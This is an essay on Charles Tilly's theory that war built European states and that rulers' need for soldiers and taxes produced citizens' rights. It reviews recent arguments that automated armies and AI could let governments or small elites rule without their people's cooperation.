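# Tilly's war-making thesis and states that fight without mass armies

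## What Tilly argued about war and the state

Charles Tilly (1929–2008) was an American sociologist who argued that war made the states of Europe. Rulers fought each other constantly and needed soldiers and money, most of which had to come from people reluctant to give them up. Tilly thought that rulers built tax offices, courts and standing armies as they extracted these resources, and granted rights and seats in assemblies as they bargained for them. Some writers on AI have recently taken up his account of this bargaining, because weapons are beginning to do work that used to need soldiers. They ask what happens to the bargain if states no longer need their people to fight wars.

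### Tilly and his thesis

Tilly took his doctorate in sociology at Harvard in 1958, taught at Michigan and the New School, among other places, and spent his last years at Columbia. In its obituary, Columbia counted 51 books, some edited or co-written, and more than 600 articles, and gave his main interest as Europe since 1500. Much of this work concerns strikes, riots and revolutions, which probably helps explain why people who refuse to pay taxes feature so heavily in his theory of the state.

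The thesis appears in three main places. Tilly's own contribution to *The Formation of National States in Western Europe*, a volume he edited in 1975, contains the often-quoted sentence "War made the state, and the state made war." Ten years later, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly 1985) condensed the argument into under twenty pages and compared governments to gangsters. Tilly wrote that the essay offers "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name", so it is best read as a theory that still needed testing.

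Tilly made the full argument in his 1990 book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States, AD 990–1990*. Tarrow, a friend and co-author, calls it Tilly's most ambitious work in the memorial *Charles Tilly* (2008) and describes it as a broader version of the gangster comparison. He also concedes that scholars who study state building outside Europe have sometimes found the theory culture bound. Stuurman, in *A Millennium of European State Formation*, ranked the book with Barrington Moore's *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the 1966 classic on why some countries became democracies and others dictatorships.

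Tilly defined a national state as a centralized organization with its own departments, whose officials claim control, more or less successfully, over the main means of violence in a large, continuous territory. The definition does not mention consent, elections or the common good. It excludes most of what ruled Europe in 1400, when city-states, bishops and great lords all kept armed men.

The 1990 book uses two further terms to explain the differences between states. Coercion is any concerted action, or threat of action, that commonly harms people or damages their possessions. Capital is movable wealth and enforceable claims on it, such as coin, grain in a warehouse, or a merchant's bond. Rulers had more coercive power and merchants and bankers had more capital, but a ruler who meant to fight for long needed both.

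### Protection as a racket

The argument of Tilly's 1985 essay depends on two meanings of "protection". One is shelter from danger, as a sturdy roof gives protection from the weather. The other is what a local strongman sells when he makes shopkeepers pay him to avoid damage that he would do himself. Tilly defines a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges to remove it.

Governments often fit this description. They provoke or invent foreign dangers, and their own soldiers and tax collectors may be the largest danger their subjects face. They differ from gangsters in having legitimacy, which Tilly, following the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, defines as the probability that other authorities will back up a government's decisions. He adds that these authorities are more likely to back a government that commands a lot of force.

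Tilly thought that, at least for Europe in the past few centuries, describing the people who made wars and built states as "coercive and self-seeking entrepreneurs" came much closer to the facts than three rival explanations. These were a social contract, a market in which willing customers buy the services of armies and states, and a society whose shared norms call forth a certain kind of government. He said he did not mean to brand every general and statesman a murderer or a thief.

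Tilly illustrates the finances with an example from Frederic Lane, an economic historian of Venice. In it, a prince spends 50 million pounds holding off foreign enemies and keeping his subjects under control, and collects 75 million from those subjects in taxes. He keeps the remaining 25 million, which Lane called tribute. Subjects may also gain. If a merchant pays 10 pounds in tax for safe access to world markets, and foreign competitors pay their own princes 15 for the same access, the merchant has a 5-pound advantage, which Lane called protection rent.

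What happens to the 25 million depends on who owns the government. If citizens really owned it, they would push both the costs and the tribute down. A self-interested monarch would push the tribute as high as it would go. If the managers owned it, as in Tilly's example of a military junta, they would do the same and also raise their own wages.

Tilly admired the scheme but thought that Lane had spoiled it by treating taxpayers as customers, free to refuse payment so long as they took the consequences. Lane assumed that the prince could raise the 75 million. Suppose a new kind of force now does the same job for 30 million instead of 50. A self-interested monarch then keeps 45 million and, in Lane's scheme, has no reason to share it. Only his subjects can change that, by making the 75 million hard to collect. In Tilly's account, rights came from the promises a prince had to make in order to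 collect the money.

### From war to lasting organization

Lane had put every use of state violence under one heading. Tilly separated four, and noted what each tends to leave behind:

- War making is the removal or neutralizing of rivals outside the state's territory. It leaves armies, navies and their supply services.
- State making is the same work done on rivals inside the territory, such as lords with private troops. It leaves instruments of surveillance and control.
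- Protection is the same work done on the enemies of the state's clients, who in earlier Europe were typically landlords, churchmen and the monarch's armed retainers. It leaves courts and representative assemblies, through which those clients claim the protection due to them.
- Extraction is the taking of men, money, food and equipment for the other three. It runs from plunder to bureaucratic taxation, and it leaves tax offices and accounts.

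("State making" in this list is narrower than in the essay's title, where it means the growth of the whole apparatus.)

The four activities reinforce one another, in a sequence that Tilly calls idealized. A great lord fights well enough to dominate a large territory. More war requires more men, arms, food, lodging and transport, so the lord takes more from the people who live there. To do that, the lord needs collectors, account keepers and police, and must get rid of or buy off local magnates, who have their own claims on the same peasants. The lord also makes deals with particular classes, whose members lend money, supply expertise or help keep everyone else obedient, and get protection against their own rivals in return. The collectors and account keepers stay on after the fighting stops and make the next round of extraction easier.

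Before the seventeenth century, no king could fight a war without magnates who brought their own armies, and those magnates were also the most likely to rebel. In England, the Tudors broke up the magnates' bands of retainers and tore down their fortresses. In France, Louis XIII began destroying the castles of rebel lords in the 1620s on the advice of his minister Richelieu, but the crown did not gain a monopoly of force for another half-century.

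Taxes and debts seldom fell back to their old level after a war. Tilly cites the rise in British taxes from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. France's royal debt grew from 300 million francs in 1595 to about 3 billion, or some eighteen years of royal revenue, when Louis XIV died in 1715.

Tilly insists that the people who made national states neither intended to create them nor, as a rule, foresaw them. They wanted to beat their competitors and enjoy the advantages of power in a secure territory. The rights their subjects gained must have been unintended too, since kings called assemblies to get taxes, not to grant rights.

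Tilly was also wary of explaining states by their weapons. The economic historian Richard Bean had argued that better cannon in the fifteenth century gave large, centralized states the advantage. Tilly replied that effective artillery arrived too late to have given them that advantage, and that builders soon countered it with a new style of fortification. He kept a weaker version of Bean's idea, that different kinds of armed force cost very different amounts and give rulers different degrees of control over opponents, at home and abroad. An argument about automated weapons that builds on Tilly therefore has to show how the machines affect the cost of force and the control a ruler gets from it.

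The 1990 book divides the thousand years into four periods, according to how rulers got their soldiers and their money. The dates are rough and vary from one part of Europe to another:

- Patrimonialism, up to the fifteenth century: kings fought with feudal levies, town militias and other customary forces, and lived on rents and tribute from lands under their direct control.
- Brokerage, about 1400 to 1700: contractors recruited most of the soldiers, for hire, and rulers depended on independent financiers for loans and for the collection of taxes.
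- Nationalization, about 1700 to 1850: states raised mass armies and navies from their own populations and took over the collection of taxes themselves.
- Specialization, from about 1850 to the recent past: the military became a separate branch of government, representative bodies gained real influence over its budget, and states took on welfare, regulation and much else.

Citizen armies appear late in Tilly's account. For most of the period he describes, rulers fought largely with other kinds of soldiers, and they mainly wanted money and supplies from their ordinary subjects.

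### Two claims under one name

Readers of Tilly often conflate two claims that need different evidence. The first is that war built strong states. States that prepared for war grew larger, more centralized and better at collecting taxes, and many that did not prepare disappeared. Political scientists call theories "bellicist" if they explain the form of states by war and preparation for war.

This first claim is less simple than the famous sentence suggests. Duck of Minerva (2013), a blog on international politics, published a complaint that scholars invariably read Tilly as saying "more war, more state", which is a plausible reading of his early work but a poor one of the 1990 book. Tilly had already argued in the 1985 essay that a government's size depended both on how much war it made and on how hard it was to extract resources from the country. Brandenburg-Prussia had a small population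 and large neighbors, so it needed an immense apparatus to maintain an army that could match theirs. England needed only a relatively small fiscal apparatus because it had plenty of trade, which is cheap to tax because goods pass through ports.

Tilly's second claim is that extraction for war produced rights. Where ordinary people resisted hard enough, rulers got what they needed by conceding rights, assemblies, courts or other limits on their own power. Tilly calls this exchange bargaining, though rulers usually had armed force behind their demands.

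A state can satisfy the first claim but not the second, as Prussia did in Tilly's account. He writes that its military effort "militarized and bureaucratized much of German social life", but he credits its subjects with no matching gain in liberty. So the considerable evidence that wars enlarged treasuries and ministries does not by itself show that they expanded anyone's rights.

Machines that fight would affect the two claims differently. A state that bought many of them would still need revenue, factories and officials, so war might go on building strong states much as before. The second claim is more vulnerable because it depends on rulers needing something their people can refuse. How much of that need would disappear depends on what exactly the machines replace.

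A mass army is a large force that a state draws from its own population, usually by conscription. European states developed mass armies in the period of nationalization and later sent them into two world wars. An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An automated army, which no state has yet, is a force in which machines do most of the fighting, driving, guarding, repairing and supplying that soldiers do now. A government could own thousands of autonomous weapons and still depend on many people to move and repair them and to hold the ground they had cleared. A government with an automated army would need few soldiers, but it would still have to raise the money to pay for it.

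## How the demand for soldiers and money produced rights

Tilly describes the bargaining in the 1985 essay, two chapters of the 1990 book and a later article on French citizenship, but never as a single formula. The emphasis shifts, but the sequence is recognizably the same. A rival arms, the ruler looks for men and money, and the people who have them resist. At some point the ruler finds it easier to make concessions than to take what he needs by force, and the next ruler who wants a war has to work through those concessions.

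### From a rival's army to a subject's right

In Tilly's 1990 book, a ruler whose neighbor has doubled his army can keep up by seizing, making or buying armed force. Seizing means pressing sailors, requisitioning horses and grain, or ordering a lord's armed followers into royal service. Making means building arsenals and training troops. Buying means hiring soldiers from someone who has them ready, often with their officers and weapons. The choice determines whom the ruler has to deal with, since buying requires people with money he can borrow or tax, while seizing requires the peasants who have the horses and sons.

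In a 1982 draft of "War Making and State Making as Organized Crime," Tilly added that war led power holders to help the people who could help them borrow and buy to accumulate capital. So merchants and bankers probably received favors well before most taxpayers won any concessions.

Tilly thought that people resisted direct seizure more than they resisted taxes. A household that owes a tax can choose how to raise the money, such as by selling a pig or sending someone out to work for wages. The ruler can also spread a tax thinly or include it in the price of salt. A requisition takes a particular horse, perhaps a week before the harvest, and a recruiting officer takes a particular son while the neighbor's son stays at home. Where enough money circulated, rulers therefore had good reason to tax people and pay for what they needed, although taxes still caused plenty of revolts. Mass conscription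 brought direct seizure back on an enormous scale. Tilly wrote in the 1990 book that states which relied on it, along with very heavy taxes and the conversion of industry to war, became more vulnerable to popular resistance and more answerable to popular demands than any states before them. Writers who worry about automated armies are in effect asking whether states that no longer need mass conscription will become less vulnerable to that resistance and less answerable to those demands.

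Tilly used "bargaining" in a broad sense. It included pleading with a parliament and buying off town officials with tax exemptions, but also what happened after a failed revolt. Troops would hang a few ringleaders. The crown would then pardon everyone who now paid up, and its officials would announce how people could lawfully complain in future, by petition, lawsuit or local assembly. Even a failed revolt could therefore give subjects new legal means of complaint, which workers and bourgeois later used to press for wider rights and direct representation.

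Louis XIV is a harder case for the thesis. *Extraction and Democracy*, Tilly's essay in a volume edited by Martin, Mehrotra and Prasad (2010), describes how tax rebellions repeatedly tore France apart before 1653, and how Louis then put them down so ferociously that they almost disappeared. He went on to finance wars of unprecedented cost. Tilly nevertheless argues that Louis "indirectly opened a path toward democratization" by building up the central state. This claim is difficult to test because Louis died 74 years before the Revolution, and after that long, almost any king who left a working tax system could be given the same credit.

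Louis XIV bargained with a narrow group. He raised much of his money through forced loans and the sale of offices, which came with privileges. The crown could revoke some of these privileges and renegotiate them for more money, so a wealthy office holder in 1700 had won a concession in Tilly's sense, but not a very secure one. Peasants in districts that had rebelled had mostly faced soldiers rather than won concessions.

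openDemocracy's *War and social movements in age of globalization* criticizes Tilly for making little attempt to connect his top-down account of war and the state with his bottom-up research on protest. That seems a little harsh, since popular resistance turns extraction into rights in his account, but the 1985 essay does cover the resisters only briefly.

Finally, states' dependence on civilians constrained how they could fight the next war. Janoski (1998), in *Momentous Change in Citizenship over Centuries*, borrows Tilly's image of European states evolving over a thousand years "from wasps to locomotives". The early tribute-taking states were fierce and light, and they stung people and moved on. Their successors took on activities and commitments that needed constant support from a civilian population and a civilian staff. Tilly compares that support to the rails a locomotive needs to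 run. A king with a war chest and a few thousand hired men could start a campaign when he liked, but a government that relied on annual taxes had to keep the taxpayers, the assembly and its own clerks cooperating for as long as the war lasted.

### Direct rule and what it cost

For most of the period Tilly describes, a king could not reach ordinary households directly. Tilly's 1995 article *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* lists the people and bodies through whom the French monarchy ruled before 1789: provincial estates, town governments, chartered guilds, hereditary military governors, judges who owned their offices, religious institutions, and thousands of nobles with their own privileges. Financiers lent the crown money and collected its taxes in return for wide powers to enrich themselves at public expense. Even the intendants, royal agents who served at the king's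 pleasure, got things done by building up clients and regional alliances.

Tilly calls rule through intermediaries "indirect rule." Under direct rule, a hierarchy of state officials runs from the capital down to each locality, or even each household, in roughly the same pattern everywhere. Direct rule appeals to a ruler at war because intermediaries keep part of what they collect and usually know better than he does what their district could pay. They can also refuse his demands, and the most powerful can rebel.

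Once rulers stopped governing through lords and town councils, the state had to deal with the population itself. Under indirect rule, a villager owed dues to a lord and obedience to a town council, and had few dealings with the state that either side could enforce. An official with a list of households and a standard tax rate created such dealings, because the villager could appeal against the assessment or ask why the next village paid less. Tilly defines citizenship as a continuing series of transactions between persons and the agents of a state, in which both sides have enforceable rights and obligations because the person belongs to a category, such as the native-born. His article sketches the process as two parallel lines. The upper line runs from military activity to state expansion and then to direct rule. The lower line runs from popular resistance to struggle, bargaining and citizenship.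 Military growth sets off the resistance, and the bargaining helps to build direct rule, since every intervention, arrest and settlement leaves some office or procedure behind.

By Tilly's figures, taxes in France rose from about 50 hours of a laborer's wages a year in 1600 to almost 700 hours in 1963. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, that is less than a fortnight's pay in 1600 and about a third of the year's pay in 1963. I doubt that any amount of policing could have raised taxes that far by itself.

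By 1963 taxes also paid for schools, pensions and family allowances, so people had reasons unrelated to war to keep paying them.

Rulers bargained with different groups in different regions. In Hungary, where nobles ran great estates and had their own armed men, rulers mostly co-opted the nobles. In commercial Holland, the bourgeois who already dominated the cities had much more say. City-states had something like direct rule while intermediaries still governed most of Europe, and the Ottoman Empire approached direct rule only as it was collapsing. Tilly nonetheless thought that some version of the chain from military activity to citizenship held in almost every European state.

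### Seysses, April 1793

Revolutionary France is Tilly's main example, though its history is more complicated than his model. The first revolutionary constitution had divided men into "active" citizens, who could vote because they were independent and paid enough tax, and "passive" ones, who could not. In the autumn of 1792, with the country at war, the revolutionaries abolished the distinction. Their main argument was that a man liable for military service should help elect the government for which he risked his life. Wage earners without property could now vote if they swore an oath to defend the nation and the constitution. Women, servants, vagabonds and criminals still could not.

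The militia opened to poorer men in much the same way. Before 1789, civic militias had generally enrolled well-off men and excluded those without property. In 1790 the new National Guard admitted only active citizens, and a man had to enroll in it to count as an active citizen. In 1792 and 1793 many units let in much poorer men because the government needed every patriotic man it could find.

By the spring of 1793 France was fighting Austria, Prussia, Britain, Spain, Holland and Sardinia. In March the Republic called for a great levy of troops, though this was not yet conscription in the strict sense. Each locality had to fill a quota with volunteers, by public election or by drawing lots among single, able-bodied men. Anyone who could afford a replacement could buy one.

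Seysses, a village about 17 kilometers southwest of Toulouse, was due to choose its recruits on April 8. That day a resident named Jean Sautet complained to the chief legal officer of the département. He said he had been waiting for confession the day before when a crowd with sabers and guns came down the village street, shouting that they should kill all the patriots. ("Patriots" meant active supporters of the revolutionary regime, and the word was not always a compliment.) When the priest went out to send them away, they shouted louder that the government was risking citizens' lives by conscripting them, and that people should therefore exterminate the patriots.

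The département's council sent one of its members to Seysses with at least two hundred National Guards. They had orders to search for weapons and to arrest the instigators, any émigrés, and any "refractory" priests (those who had refused an oath to the new state church). The villagers had to pay for the expedition.

There was similar trouble in Toulouse and several nearby places, some of it over the new taxes that came with the levy. In the west, resistance to the levy grew into the civil war of the Vendée. One grievance was that the Republic's own officials were exempt from service so that they could continue their revolutionary work at home.

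The order of events fits poorly with a simple exchange of votes for soldiers. The vote came before the levy, yet the men of Seysses still resisted, and their riot won them no new right. The episode supports a looser claim, that the need for soldiers gave the revolutionaries a reason to widen the vote and gave everyone a new vocabulary for arguing about it. The crowd at Seysses, at least in Sautet's report, objected to what the government was doing to "citizens".

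Forrest (1993), in *Citizenship and Military Service*, dates the introduction of universal conscription to the *levée en masse* of 1793, the mass call-up that followed the spring levy, and the Jourdan Law of 1798. Many men still evaded service. Figures that Tilly takes from Forrest's work show that, from about 1798 to 1805, almost every département south of a line from La Rochelle to Lyon listed at least 30 percent of its conscripts as deserters or no-shows. Only four départements north of the line reached that level. Yet this resistance coincided with Napoleon's rise and a new national police, and manhood suffrage did not return until 1848. For half a century, the French state took men in large numbers without offering most of them a real vote. Access to state courts, which the Revolution gave to virtually everyone, proved more durable than the vote.

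### What depended on soldiers

Toward the end of the 1995 article Tilly says what he thinks democracy rests on. He breaks it into four elements and proposes a social basis for each:

| Element | What it depends on, according to Tilly |
|---|---|
| Broad citizenship | Extensive taxation at home; broad class coalitions; direct recruitment of large armed forces at home |
| Equal citizenship | The creation and growth of electoral systems; broad coalitions that include people already in power |
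| Binding consultation of citizens | Representation in decisions about taxes; civilian control of the military; extensive taxation at home |
| Protection from arbitrary state action | Alliances between old powerholders and large, relatively powerless groups; civilian control of the military |

Recruitment appears once in Tilly's list, as a support for the breadth of citizenship. Domestic taxation appears twice, and Tilly contrasts it with revenue that a state draws directly from exports, which presumably lets a government fund itself without asking its citizens. Going by this list, an army without soldiers would remove one support for one element and would not affect the tax bargain.

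That is probably too comforting, for two reasons. First, Tilly also says that all these foundations grew up partly as by-products of military expansion, when rulers had to bargain with civilians for men and supplies. Second, he thought recruitment at home helped bring armies under civilian control. Soldiers from the domestic population could less easily live by preying on their countrymen, so states housed and supplied them separately, and the armies came to depend on money from legislatures and on civilian offices that handled finance and supply. An automated army would also need money and supplies, but it would have no soldiers drawn from the population.

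A state can have broad citizenship without being democratic. Tilly scores each element of democracy from 0 to 1 and calls a state with broad, equal citizenship but no consultation or protection a populist dictatorship. Mussolini and Hitler both emphasized the bonds of citizenship. Military service does not necessarily bring democracy either. Prussia, an earlier example, drilled its subjects without giving them much liberty.

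### Five conditions

Critics often treat Tilly's theory as a universal law and then object that war has not had the same effects everywhere. Hui, in *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese Statemaking*, answers that he avoided universal laws and offered causal mechanisms, with several possible paths depending on how coercion and capital combine. If that is right, the useful thing to know is when the mechanism runs and when it stalls. Tilly did not draw up a list of conditions. The five below are a reconstruction from his work:

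1. **Rivalry.** Rivals force the ruler to prepare for war. A ruler without serious rivals can live on existing revenue and has less need to ask anyone for more.
2. **Withholding.** The people who hold what war needs are able to withhold it. They can hide grain, move their money abroad, desert or rebel. Ownership is not enough if the owner can do none of these things.
3. **No cheaper outside source.** The ruler cannot get the same resources for less from someone else, such as hired soldiers, a foreign ally or the buyers of the country's exports. A machine that replaces a soldier belongs here too.
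4. **Costly force.** Taking the resources by force costs more than conceding something for them. The cost includes the troops who do the taking, and also the harvests they ruin and the taxpayers they drive away.
5. **Persistence.** The concession outlasts the need that produced it, because people have organized around it or because taking it back would be expensive.

The first four factors explain why a ruler grants a right, while persistence explains why later generations still have it. Tilly was not confident that rights would last. He pointed out that many African and Latin American countries had swung between wider and narrower citizenship since the Second World War, and he expected globalization to weaken citizenship wherever it left states less able to keep their commitments.

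These are conditions for only one route to rights. Tilly says that states outside Europe need not repeat the path through militarization and struggle. Decolonization, conquest or a wave of protest can quickly break up an existing order, and since 1793 reformers have had working models to copy and foreign governments to support them. A country that got its constitution in one of these ways might depend much less on any bargain over soldiers.

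### The conditions in numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how the conditions interact. A ruler needs an army because a rival has one. Taking the men by force would cost him 60 in total, including police and lost harvests. The smallest concession that would persuade them to serve willingly, perhaps an assembly with a say over taxes, would cost him 30. A substitute, such as a hired army, would cost 50.

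| Force | Concession | Substitute | What the ruler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 50 | Concedes |
| 60 | 30 | 20 | Buys the substitute, and has to raise 20 |
| 10 | 30 | 50 | Takes the men by force |

In the first row, the ruler concedes. His subjects could have held out for more, because he would concede up to 50 before turning to the substitute. If the price of the substitute falls to 35, he still concedes, but the most they can demand falls from 50 to 35. As machines get cheaper, people could therefore lose bargaining power for years before any ruler stopped needing them.

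In the second row, the substitute costs 20 and the ruler no longer needs soldiers. Unless he has his own source of revenue, such as an oil field, he has to raise the 20 from someone. Suppose merchants will pay it in return for control over how he spends it, and giving up that control costs him another 5. The substitute then costs him 25 in total, which is less than the 30 for soldiers. If the merchants insist on terms that cost him 12, the total is 32 and he is better off using soldiers. He has to bargain either way, but in the first case he bargains with people who have money, and young men who can offer only military service lose their bargaining power.

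Cheap force is worse for everyone but the ruler. At a cost of 10 he takes the men and bargains with nobody. If he can collect taxes at a similar price, the second round of bargaining disappears as well, and it no longer matters much who has the money. (Real rulers do not know these costs in advance. They find out by sending two hundred guards to a village.)

The ruler faces a different comparison with rights he has already granted. If keeping them would cost him 30 over the rest of his reign, and revoking them would cost 45 in strikes, riots and resignations by officials, he keeps them even if he no longer needs soldiers. But if keeping them cost 30 every year and revoking them cost 45 only once, the cost of keeping them would exceed the cost of revoking them during the second year. The cost of revoking rights is also tied to the cost of force, because both come largely from making unwilling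 people obey. Whatever reduced the cost of force from 60 to 10 would probably reduce the cost of revoking rights too, and if that fell below 30, he would have a reason to revoke them.

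## The argument that automated armies end the bargain

Writers who worry about automated armies think that a ruler with enough fighting machines would need few soldiers, so a refusal to serve would not hurt him. If machines also did most of the paid work, he could live on taxes from the firms that owned them, and ordinary taxpayers would lose their leverage too. Surveillance and robotic police would make it easy to deal with anyone who objected. Of the five conditions, the third would fail first, because the machines would be the cheaper outside source. Withholding service or taxes would then achieve nothing, the ruler could easily use force, and old rights would last only until someone powerful had a reason to remove them.

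Most of these writers expect rivalry between states, the first condition, to continue, and their argument depends on it. They argue that a hostile neighbor, who in Tilly's account drives a ruler to ask his subjects for help, will instead drive him to replace them with machines before the neighbor does the same with his own.

Few writers who make this argument start from Tilly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, cite his 1990 book in a long argument that people could lose their influence over the state without any sudden takeover by machines. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) cites the same book for the link between European wars and modern taxation, and adds that people who have to pay taxes are more likely to demand representation, but it is about tax policy rather than armies. The other writers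 reason similarly but start from Hobbes, the economics of democracy, or research on oil states.

### Armies without citizens

An early version of the argument appears in a single sentence of Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a book mostly about the mathematics of safe AI. Hibbard warned that military AI could let a small group rule humanity by force, "without needing the cooperation of citizen soldiers". Lawyers were then debating whether to ban autonomous weapons, partly because machines might kill the wrong people. Hibbard expected robot weapons to eventually become more precise than soldiers, and thought that rule by a small group was the greater danger in the long run. In his scenario, the conditions of withholding and costly force no longer hold, and a group that ruled all of humanity would also have no rivals.

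As a technical remedy, Hibbard proposed AI systems that choose their actions according to human values, which he thought would be unlikely to stage a coup for a ruling elite. But an elite that wanted obedient weapons would presumably not order systems that might refuse its commands.

The historian Harold James (2023) argued that the mass wars of the twentieth century pushed states toward democracy, and that war fought through technology moves power away from the people again. Slides published by NSI (2020), a research company, extend the argument to factory work. According to the slides, once machines do the work of both soldiers and factory workers, the masses lose their value in both roles, and robotic police can hold them in check. The same slides also give a reason for doubt, since they describe war as knowledge intensive and say that mechanization increases the thinking war requires.

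Von Knebel (2026) gives the most detailed treatment of the army in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on why elites shared power. He finds three reasons: economic growth that narrowed the gap between classes, the need for large armies, and the rising value of educated workers. Leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they gave political rights to the men who served. The vote was a good reward because it was hard to take back, and soldiers who had it could press the government to keep other promises, such as pensions, after the war. Wars also required higher taxes, and taxpayers asked for the vote in return. This is close to Tilly's bargain, although von Knebel does not cite Tilly.

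Von Knebel concludes that if machines do most of the fighting, governments will no longer have to offer the vote as compensation for conscription. This challenges the third condition. He expects drones to reduce how much governments rely on people, but not to replace everyone soon. He also thinks citizens may keep some protection because their taxes pay for wars.

Von Knebel thinks the automation of ordinary work and the inequality that may follow threaten democracies most, while military automation and cheaper repression play "a contributing role". He bases this ranking on judgment rather than measurement, and admits that modern democracy is too young to offer many cases. The ranking also depends on which cases he counts. He concentrates on transitions that leaders started or helped along, and sets revolutions aside. This favors explanations based on what elites wanted, and mostly leaves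 out the people who deserted, rioted and hid their grain, though Tilly's mechanism does not work without them.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of armed citizens produced democracy. He finds little correlation between gun ownership and democratic government, and cites Libya, where people owned 15.5 guns per 100 inhabitants in 2007 but still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. He accepts that autonomous weapons might spread to groups outside the state. Governments would then have a new reason to appease the public with political rights, though the weapons would also reach terrorists.

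He treats the survival of democracy as a separate question. Democracies have lasted, he argues, because they tended to grow faster, win more of their wars and handle information better than dictatorships. Automation could give dictatorships the same advantages. This threatens the fifth condition, persistence, even if no ruler revokes any rights, because states that had granted rights would lose ground to states that had not.

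### States that do not need taxpayers

Kulveit and colleagues write that states depend on their citizens for tax revenue, for the staff of the security apparatus, and for the legal system. They argue that institutions serve human interests partly because they need people to function. As AI takes over the work, that reason weakens, even if elections go on as before and nobody decides to end the bargain.

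The three dependencies bear on different conditions. AI would be an outside source of revenue, much as oil is for some governments. Soldiers and police officers who may refuse an order make force harder to use, and a machine that always obeys makes it easier. The legal system fits Tilly's scheme less neatly, since a ruler does not extract court judgments from his subjects as he extracts taxes. It probably matters most for persistence, because a right has little effect unless judges, lawyers and clerks will act on it. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI would make liberties easier to roll back. The imaginary ruler who kept old rights because revoking them would cost him 45 might then be able to revoke them at a cost of only 20.

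*When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, a commentator's essay, treats the same dependence as a veto. However many divisions powerful people command, they need others to keep them alive and comfortable, and those others can refuse to work. If AI runs the factories, drives the trucks and fights the wars, people lose that veto. The essay extends the second condition, withholding, from war to all of social life.

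Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, emphasize money more. They think governments and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or by threatening the regime. AI that replaced human labor would remove the first reason. Governments would then resemble rentier states, which live on income from oil or another resource and so have little financial reason to educate their citizens.

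Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse had taken hold once the revenue of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked like that of an oil state. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country and 6.5 percent in the United States. By this measure, governments still relied heavily on people. But the measure would miss an automated army, which a government could build and pay for out of ordinary income taxes.

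A government that does not need its people's taxes may still choose to look after them, but this does not give them the say over government that Tilly's theory is about. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on the use of AI, says that most citizens of oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is a poor description of Oman, where child mortality fell from 159 per thousand in 1971 to 9 in 2010, according to research that Drago and Laine quote. In Equatorial Guinea, which had roughly similar resource income per person, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Autocrats ruled both countries throughout this period.

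The proposed tax is also an odd remedy for the problem *Position* describes. *Position* urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to care about citizens. A tax on AI would give a government money to spend on people, but it would not make the government need them. If it replaced income tax, the government would depend on them even less.

Drago and Laine admit that culture and institutions change slowly, and think that voters in healthy democracies might still vote their way out of the problem. This relies on the fifth condition to make up for the loss of the others. Drago and Laine doubt that inertia can prevent incentives from changing culture and institutions in the long run.

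An earlier essay, *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel 2021), considers what elites lose under democracy. It follows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites accept democracy when they have less to fear from its policies or more to fear from revolt. Industrialization gave them less to fear from democratic policies, because a factory is harder to divide among peasants than a landowner's estate and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. It also gave them more to fear from revolt, because crowds gathered in cities and because states came to rely on mass armies, whose men could refuse conscription until they received concessions. This last point is almost exactly Tilly's bargain, though Garfinkel doesn't draw on Tilly.

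Automation would reverse both changes. Strikes and draft refusal would stop working, and a large class of people living on welfare would have good reason to demand redistribution. The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise* similarly predicts that the upper class will have too much to lose from democratic policies. This adds to the fourth condition, because concessions can become more expensive. If voters' demands raised the cost of a concession from 30 to 55, the imaginary ruler would buy the substitute army at 50, even though machines were no cheaper than before.

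Garfinkel would also bet against democracy lasting, because it was very rare for about five thousand years and has been common for perhaps two hundred. He warns, though, that theories of why it spread are hard to confirm. Nearly all of the historical record comes from farming societies, so it is a good guide to the future only if an automated economy resembles a farming one in the ways that kept people powerless, which is the point in dispute.

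### A bargain with fewer people in it

Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, agrees that citizens are losing power but thinks the firms that make the machines are gaining it. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people create a sovereign by giving up their own use of force. As Severini reads him, the sovereign's power still comes from the people it commands, and they can take it back if the sovereign fails in its duties. They do this by dodging the draft, deserting or mutinying, which Severini calls "solved problems when robots predominate". His conclusion is close to Tilly's theory, but he bases it on the social contract, which Tilly thought a poor account of how European states arose.

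Firms can also withhold what a state needs. They design, program and maintain the machines, and a state that relies on them cannot easily go elsewhere. Severini expects competition between states to favor those that accept this dependence and organize themselves around a new social contract that represents the firms. The machines would then be an outside source, as the third condition describes, but their sellers could make demands. The bargain would survive but include far fewer people. This would be a little like Tilly's period of brokerage, when rulers depended on military contractors and independent financiers.

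A government could try to seize the firms. Severini replies that their value lies in their ability to keep inventing, which seizure would destroy, and asks how many employees of the AI company Anthropic would stay if the United States nationalized it. This argument works only while employees can join another laboratory and weapons change so fast that last year's are of little use. A government that took over the whole industry might keep most of the staff. If a government wanted machines mainly to control its own population, the ones it had seized might be enough.

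Severini also explains why some states will automate sooner than others. Ukraine is short of people, so even inferior robots are worth buying if they save soldiers and workers. Russia has less reason to switch because it can mobilize far more men and has poorer access to advanced electronics. If he is right, machines will replace soldiers first where soldiers are scarce, which is also where conscripts could otherwise have asked for the most in return.

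### Riflemen, rowers and drone pilots

The 2026 post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* traces this history through changes in weapons. Highly trained, armored horsemen favored rule by a few. Gunpowder gave the advantage back to larger forces, so knights could no longer be sure of putting down a peasant revolt. Mass-produced smart weapons may now reverse this, because a state's ability to make them need not depend on its popularity, and robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse. Taxes on ordinary labor might also matter less than control of automated infrastructure.

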